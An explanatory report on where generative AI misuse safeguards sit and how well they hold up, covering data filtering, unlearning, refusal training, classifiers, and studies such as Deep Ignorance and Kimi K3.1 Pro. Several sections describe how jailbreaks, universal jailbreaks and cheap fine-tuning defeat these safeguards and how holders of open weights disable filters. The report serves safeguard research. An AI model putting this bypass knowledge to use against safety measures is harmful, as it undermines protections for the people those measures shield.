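# Where in the pipeline should generative AI safeguards sit?

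## What are the layers, and what would count as stopping misuse?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Most users want nothing harmful, but some ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or for a sexual picture of a real person. Developers try to prevent this misuse with safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the word for technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Developers can place these measures at almost any point between collecting the training data and delivering an answer, and a measure at any one of these points is a safeguard layer. Developers increasingly combine several layers, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth.

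A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output it computes from a given input. In pretraining, a language model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of chosen examples to change how the model behaves or teach it a speciality.

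Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text.

### A request to a text model

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot how to produce a nerve agent. The developer's earliest chance to prevent a useful answer was when it assembled the training data. Training-data removal means taking out harmful or dual-use material (material with both legitimate and harmful uses) before the model learns from it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes using keyword filters and automated classifiers to do this. It also warns that removing all dual-use material would badly damage a model's value for science, medicine and security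 work.

After pretraining, the developer can try unlearning, which means fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly so that it loses the chosen knowledge. Refusal training usually follows. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer, until it turns down questions like the one about the nerve agent. Refusal training leaves whatever the model knew about nerve agents in its weights.

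The remaining layers act while the service runs. A prompt classifier, often a smaller model, checks the question before the chatbot answers and can block it. The developer can also run a probe, a very small classifier that detects signs of harmful content in the numbers the model computes as it writes. An output classifier checks the answer, either whole or in pieces as they appear. An exchange classifier checks the question and answer together.

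A user who is refused an answer but still wants it will look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Developers therefore act on accounts as well as on single requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies its customers' identities, bans repeat offenders, reports the worst of them to the authorities, pays for reported jailbreaks, and retrains its model and classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

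### A request to an image model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how a hosted service handles a request for a sexual picture of a named person. OpenAI had already used classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data. When the request arrives, a language model checks it against the company's policy and can refuse it before anything reaches the image generator. A separate monitor then checks the prompt and any uploaded photograph. If a picture is generated, the same monitor checks it before the user sees it.

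A developer can also use concept erasure between training and release, which changes an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style. It is the counterpart of unlearning in a text model.

Refusal training changes the text model's own weights, while in OpenAI's image service a language model in front of the generator refuses requests. Someone who obtained only the image generator would not have that safeguard.

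### Removing an ability and blocking access to it

Training-data removal, unlearning and concept erasure are meant to remove an ability. Refusal training and classifiers leave the ability in place and are meant to keep users from using it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). A developer can argue inability, meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. If the model has the capability, the developer needs red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards to measure how well they work.

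The distinction matters because it determines what a user gets from a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak that defeats refusal training gives the user whatever the model knows, but it may produce only guesswork if the model never learned the subject.

A layer doesn't always do what it is meant to do, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which unlearning hid hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which makes that sort of unlearning another way to block access. Even when a model lacks the knowledge, a user can paste documents into the prompt, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that a capable model may piece together the missing knowledge from harmless sources.

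### Three adversaries

How much a layer protects against misuse depends on what the adversary can control. A prompt-only user can submit text and perhaps images but cannot change the service. This user has to get past every layer through inputs alone, though published jailbreaks may save much of the work.

A fine-tuning customer sends the developer a file of examples and can then use the altered model, which still runs on the developer's machines. The classifiers stay on, and the developer can screen the file for harmful content. But the customer can now change the model's weights through the examples, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful ones have sometimes been enough to undo safety training.

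A weight holder has a copy of the model itself, usually because the developer released it as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Someone who stole the weights would have the same access. Casper and colleagues say a weight holder can trivially disable external filters. The developer cannot monitor how people use these copies or recall them.

The table shows which layers each adversary can simply switch off, without having to outwit them.

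| Layer | Prompt-only user | Fine-tuning customer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data removal | No | No, but can try to teach the missing material | No, but can train the missing material back in |
| Unlearning or concept erasure | No | No, but fine-tuning may undo it | No, but brief fine-tuning often undoes it |
| Refusal training | No, needs a jailbreak | Nearly, if harmful examples get past screening | Nearly, with a little fine-tuning |
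| Prompt classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Probe during generation | No | No | Yes |
| Output or exchange classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Account monitoring and bans | No | No | Yes |

Someone who lacks the skill to remove a model's safeguards can still get a version without them. Tse and colleagues sort adversaries by skill and resources, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with means comparable to a developer's, but they consider what passes between these tiers more important than any single tier. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

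### Four measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts in a test that end with the user receiving the harmful output. OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 service with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09%, the attack success rate, led to an unsafe picture being shown. The results varied widely by type of harm. Only 10.4% of sexual prompts led to a safe picture and 89.1% were blocked, while the proportions for hate prompts were roughly reversed.

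An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If a user made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1.09% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9891¹⁰⁰, or about two in three. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who keeps trying may lose the account, but repeated attempts clearly raise the chance of success. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts.

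A false positive is a legitimate request or output that a safeguard blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic it blocks. Developers often publish a related figure, the share of all traffic that the safeguard refuses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 0.05% for Anthropic's newer set of classifiers and 0.38% for an earlier one, or 500 and 3,800 refusals per million exchanges. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, but an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among some users, such as working biologists.

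The number of vulnerabilities found per unit of red-teaming effort is a better measure for attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards, as scored on a rubric. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older pair of classifiers, or roughly one per 53,000 queries. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious vulnerabilities because a single one works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to start again with each question.

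Whether testers find a jailbreak depends heavily on who they are. For a later version of the system, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of work.

Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing of the weights it takes to undo a safeguard. Researchers usually measure it by the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore an ability, counted in tokens, computing power, effort or, most often, steps. One step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences developers add after pretraining hold for several hundred steps when attacked by researchers who did not build them. Step counts can make a defence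 sound stronger than it is, because even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Stopping misuse and adding friction

A working test for whether a layer stops misuse is to ask what a determined adversary can still obtain with the best known bypass, how that compares with what other available tools offer, and what the bypass requires of the adversary. The layer stops a misuse if the unguarded model would have helped, but the adversary with the bypass ends up no better off than without the model. If the adversary still gains something, the layer adds friction, which can mean more time, money, skill or risk of exposure, or worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, using a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference worried them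 because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

Comparing an AI system with other tools is an established part of risk assessment. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed in February 2025, designed its "uplift" studies to compare what people can do with an AI system and with existing tools such as internet search. Other models belong in the comparison too. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio argues that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. A layer can therefore become less valuable without working any less well. If the misuse it blocks moves to another model, the layer has arguably not stopped it.

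Clymer and colleagues put the comparison into a formula. Expected yearly harm along one route, such as novices attempting to make a particular weapon, is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after an adversary has invested time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time adversaries are willing to invest. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

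The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an adversary with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the adversary reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days. With invented numbers, 30 requests at three a day take ten days. If jailbreaking adds 60 days, anyone who gives up before day 70 has a lower chance of success than an unguarded model would have given them by day ten. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and Google DeepMind likewise thinks more research is needed to connect the measured difficulty of reaching an ability with overall risk.

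Even so, the formula shows why friction can prevent harm without stopping determined attackers. Clymer and colleagues focus on novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If most would-be attackers are novices and most give up within weeks, a delay of months removes much of the expected harm, although an expert would still get through. Some novices will not start, because jailbreaking the model would take more time than its help would save. Even very weak barriers can help for the same reason. For example, developers can supply a guard model, which is a classifier, alongside an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues recognise that anyone with the weights can disable it, but still credit it with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users.

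This works only as long as each adversary has to put in the effort separately. Once one skilled person publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without that effort. A hosted service can respond by patching the weakness or restricting access. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the acceptable threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which is longer than the one month they allow the developer to respond. Developers can't patch or restrict copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

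Friction also prevents less misuse where a few requests are enough to cause the harm, and Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make in such cases. Someone making a fake sexual picture of a colleague needs only one successful attempt. A weapons project, by contrast, may need help over weeks, and every further request requires more evasion and gives the developer another chance to notice.

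## Does removing text before training keep a language model ignorant?

Removing text from the training data is the only safeguard that acts before a language model has learned anything harmful. Several developers report filtering their training data for safety. But EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open-weight models, points out in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that none of them had explained how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made.

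To measure the effect of removing text, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch on data that differs only in that text. This is expensive, so the published experiments mostly use small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

### Filtering 400 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind EleutherAI's post of the same name, describes one such filter in detail. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge about biological threats, meaning facts about dual-use biology and laboratory technique that someone would need before attempting anything dangerous, but that are fairly harmless in themselves.

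The filter starts with a list of about 6,000 keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract them from 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers, in an existing collection of proxy material. A program then searched each of the more than 400 million training documents for the keywords. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the corpus without further checks. This step takes very little compute because searching for words needs no AI model.

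Documents with two or more keywords can go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell proxy material from ordinary biology and general text. It estimates the probability that each document is proxy material, and the program removes those above a threshold. The classifier is meant to keep text such as a public health leaflet that mentions pathogens.

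The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing that went into training a model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI data centres.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage on higher-quality, more specialised text. The weak filter treats the main part the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% of documents because the classifier kept nearly half of those the keywords flagged.

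They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. For the filtered versions, they repeated some of the text left after filtering so that every model trained on the same amount.

### What the models failed to learn

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about 50% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models scored near chance on a version designed so that a model cannot work out the answer by comparing the options. They did somewhat better on the ordinary format, though still worse than the unfiltered model.

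Filtering barely affected unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language, although EleutherAI mentions a slight drop on one broad exam under the strong filter. The researchers were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the training documents had so little effect, and concluded that removing too little is probably a more common mistake than removing too much.

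Other teams have found similar effects. In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that also used a classifier to filter out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe both that experiment and *Deep Ignorance* as highly effective at suppressing abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

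Rathi and Radford nevertheless think a whole document is too large a unit to filter. One page in their corpus is about water-saving indoor farming and mentions salmonella in passing. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the mention of salmonella or delete the farming information with it. Even small fragments can matter. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it trained on.

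They therefore filtered individual tokens, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. To label examples, they used a tool that separates an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to medical content. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels so that filtering the whole corpus would take little compute. In the most effective version, a blank marker replaces each medical token, and the new model is not trained to predict anything at that position.

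Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in training. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C makes a certain average error on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same error with some smaller amount C′, and the slowdown is

C / C′

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The filtered models of this size scored around chance on two medical exams. Their free-text answers to common health questions scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's.

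Experiments so far suggest that larger models are not better at working out the missing knowledge from what remains. The slowdown grew with model size, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in protein language models. These models learn from chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights.

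Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. They measured how closely the models' ranking of mutations by predicted effect matched the ranking from laboratory experiments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins, but by only 0.071 for those trained without them. On other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23.

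However, the effect was uneven. Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, partly because the unfiltered models were best at them. An average can therefore make a filter look effective across a subject when it mainly affects one part.

### The cost to legitimate users

Removing data takes knowledge away from all users, whatever their intentions. A model that scores at chance on a medical exam is no use to a medical student. A false-positive rate does not measure this loss, because the service never blocks a request. The user gets a worse answer and may not realise it. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a question about dry lips by listing cancer and heart disease as possible causes.

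Developers could train a model to refuse questions about the missing subject, but the model must first recognise that subject. After refusal training, models whose pretraining data had medical tokens removed refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model can easily learn to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. They also found that the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions on infectious disease while answering those on neurology.

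Developers can also limit the drawbacks by keeping a second model for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues mention training methods that concentrate dual-use knowledge in a small part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and leave it in the restricted one, without pretraining two models.

### Training the knowledge back in

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on the text that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of proxy biology text. This was a demanding test because the papers came from the same collection as the exam questions. The filtered models improved but still ended up noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

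For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it. So did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. Developers who adapt an open-weight model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

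Ten thousand steps is far more than other defences survive, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of that length costs only about $50 in rented computing. The run did not fully close the gap, and doing so would cost more, but many individuals could afford even ten times the price. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

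They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. Creating the WMDP collections and tests reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material might be even harder to collect. But nobody knows how much material an adversary would need, or how good it would have to be.

In the protein experiment this obstacle hardly existed, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out and recovered almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Still, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard, and they suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data.

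Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They too used medicine as a stand-in. After removing the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus by tokens, they took the most medical part of what they had removed and used it as negative examples. Normal training changes the weights θ to reduce the prediction error L on the text that remains. Every 50 steps, their method also makes one change in the opposite direction, to increase the error on medical text. In simplified form, the two updates are

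θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, η is the size of a normal step and c sets how strongly to suppress the subject.

Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's error on medical papers. At 113 million parameters, models with suppression needed about three times as much text as models with filtering alone. At just over a billion parameters, they needed about 20 times as much, while the error on general text hardly changed. The side effect on biology was larger, though still smaller than the effect on medicine.

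In absolute terms, undoing these safeguards took very little text. At the largest model size, filtering alone was undone by further training on 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of one book. Token filtering took 0.23 million tokens to undo, and suppression took 2.09 million, or perhaps twenty books. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from filtered data, but an adversary who has medical text can train the model on that instead.

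The studies differ greatly in how much fine-tuning they found necessary.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | What the filter removed | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Exam questions | More than about 300 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Average error on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
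| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Average error on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Average error on viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens, mostly single amino acids |

The choice of test probably explains some of the gap between the text models. A model can reduce its average error on medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, whereas an exam question may depend on one particular fact. Rathi and Radford, who also measured average error, found that undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues, who used exam questions, found that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over the post-training methods they tested.

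A model's apparent ignorance before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse that ignorance. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the unlearning method initially reduced performance on medical questions more than suppression did, but its effect took only one-fourteenth as much fine-tuning to undo.

### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers to see how much a user gains by pasting documents into the prompt. The filtered model answered at close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

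Models that can search the web may find such documents themselves, so filtering offers less protection when the material is easy to find. The experiment probably provides little evidence about harder tasks, though, because O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the abstract. A model could pass by reading carefully, without combining several papers or working out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

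Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Circuit breaking therefore protects against this weakness only while the adversary cannot change the weights.

EleutherAI suggests that the developer of a hosted service could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and put it in a separate database that only vetted users can search. Legitimate biologists would keep most of the benefit, and the developer could withdraw access from anyone who abused it. An adversary could still paste in their own documents, so the service would also need its other checks.

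### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, tried data removal on a much larger model and for a different kind of harm. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would release the weights by November 4. In its launch post, Moonshot describes the model as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

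Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to two stages. Mid-training, which follows pretraining, used general data that included some text about security. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks, included some security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

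Moonshot then compared the released model with a build trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run the attacker's code. The unfiltered build succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81.0%. Moonshot's score for the original K3 was 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

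The unfiltered build therefore gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, and harder tasks might have shown a larger difference. But the filtered build could still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

The most likely reason is that general coding practice teaches most of the same skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what happens to unexpected input, write a program, run it and correct its mistakes. Ordinary software work involves all of this. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model improved most on tasks that required repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. The test also supplied much of the specific information needed, rather like the biology questions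 with the abstract attached.

Better general coding could still explain the large jump in hacking, even though K3.1 Pro improved much less on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects than on exploits. It scored 61.2% on that test, against K3's 55.95%. The tests differ, and small improvements can add up when a task has many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit takes ten independent steps and all must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 35% of exploits, and one that gets each right 98% of the time would finish about 82%.

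The cuts may also have missed relevant material. Since K3.1 Pro is built on K3, it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's experiment is therefore a weaker test of data removal than *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the training data from the beginning.

Moonshot reported no fine-tuning results in its launch post, so it is unclear how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points by training the model on security tasks. No outside test of the released model's hacking ability appears to have been published by early December 2026, though the testing firm Artificial Analysis assessed the model's general ability at launch.

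Moonshot's modest stated aim was that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test. On this measure, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have given attackers a better tool than V4.1-Flash, but the released version does not. The cuts may therefore have prevented some additional harm even though the model remains a capable hacking tool.

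### Facts and skills

Filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models nearly useless on the biology questions, while Moonshot's data removal only somewhat reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. One explanation is that the biology questions depend on facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents leaves a model little else to learn them from. Hacking is more of a skill, and a model can learn much of it from general programming data. On this view, data removal works when a model can't learn the same thing from the rest of its training data.

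The protein experiment allows a partial test, because some predictions about viruses depend on biology that all proteins share. Filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness, which is largely specific to viruses, more than it worsened predictions of protein stability. Fine-tuning on permitted data restored some of what the filter had removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins, but it still trailed an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning.

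Filtering can work even when the facts to be removed are common. Medicine makes up a substantial part of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used in their medical experiments, and their filter still worked. Success seems to depend on whether the filter can find nearly all the text that teaches a subject, which is harder when that text is scattered through material on many other subjects.

Filtering appears even less suited to changing how a model behaves. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss this work, suspect that a model needs little precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, and that some exposure to toxic text may help it recognise what to avoid.

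Results for the original Kimi K3 suggest that hacking ability does not simply follow from good programming. The model did well on general tests, but British and American government testers gave it a score of 32.2% for cyber ability in July 2026, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

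The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. If this explanation is right, a gap in the data did limit an otherwise strong model's hacking skill until Moonshot added far more reinforcement learning.

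The evidence suggests that missing examples can delay a skill, but enough practice on related tasks seems to make up for much of the loss. A cleaner test would train two large models from scratch, one without any security text, and then give both the same coding practice. Moonshot's comparison comes closest, but it started from a model that was already pretrained.

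## Does removing images before training prevent harmful pictures?

Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack after filtering, probably because it learned many of the skills it needed from ordinary programming. Image models have a similar weakness. A model trained on harmless photographs of children and legal adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if it never saw an abusive picture. A developer who filters an image dataset therefore has to find the harmful pictures and also decide which harmless ones to remove.

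### How developers filter images

Developers usually collect hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web. Nobody can check that many by hand, so developers rely on hash matching and classifiers.

Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already identified as illegal. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a developer can check a dataset against these lists without anyone looking at the pictures. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a copy that someone has resized or slightly altered.

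Developers find other unwanted pictures as they do unwanted text, by scoring each one with a classifier and removing those that score above a threshold. The score might be the estimated probability that an image is sexual. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful images but removes more harmless ones.

LAION (2024), a non-profit that builds open datasets, describes two filter settings for a collection of 5.8 billion images. Removing images that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their captions cut the collection by 1.1%. Removing those above 0.45 cut it by 3.0%, or 176 million images. Even a tiny change in a threshold can have a large effect if many images score close to it. The research project Knowing Machines found that a different LAION filter, which removes images that match their captions poorly, would have removed another 937 million images if its threshold had been 0.01 higher.

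Measuring a filter's mistakes requires a sample that people have labelled by hand, because the share of images removed does not show how many mistakes the filter makes. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used such samples to test more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. One sample had 1,675 images with a child and 8,262 without. The table gives approximate counts for the best detector of each type, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

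| What the detector used | Images of children missed | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 690 | 490 |
| Image only | 200 | 900 |
| Image and caption | 100 | 2,890 |

These are three different detectors, but they show the same trade-off as one detector set at three thresholds. Using the caption as well as the image halved the number of children missed but tripled the number of other pictures wrongly flagged.

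### DALL-E 2

OpenAI filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company started building its filtering classifiers with a few hundred labelled examples for each category, then improved them by having people label the images they were most likely to get wrong.

OpenAI set its filter thresholds to remove too much, reasoning that it could teach the model more later but would struggle to make it forget what it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

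OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but OpenAI gave no figures for the difference.

The filters also worsened a gender imbalance in the model's pictures. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

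OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set each image's weight to

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image counts as much as four copies. Harmless images of kinds the filter had made rarer therefore count for more. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in captions were both within about 1% of their original values. Caption words are only a rough measure of bias, but OpenAI also saw the model's pictures become more like those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

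OpenAI loosened the filters for its next model, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI also had ChatGPT refuse some requests before they reached the image model. In 2026, OpenAI still filtered explicit material from the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but it also used several other checks around the model.

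### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released the weights of its Stable Diffusion models, so it could not rely on such checks. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered adult content from the training data using a detector made by LAION. The model card, as published by Microsoft, gives a threshold of 0.1, so the filter rejected even images that the detector scored as only slightly likely to be unsafe.

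The filter removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to generate them. Some users accused the company of censorship. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting".

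Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that an open model could not contain both children and adult sexual content, so the company had to remove one. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque also pointed out that users could add adult content back by fine-tuning. Stability AI evidently did not expect the filter to stop a determined user who had the model's weights.

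Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, made by training 2.0 further on less strictly filtered data. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the new filter threshold as 0.98. Stability AI said the filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

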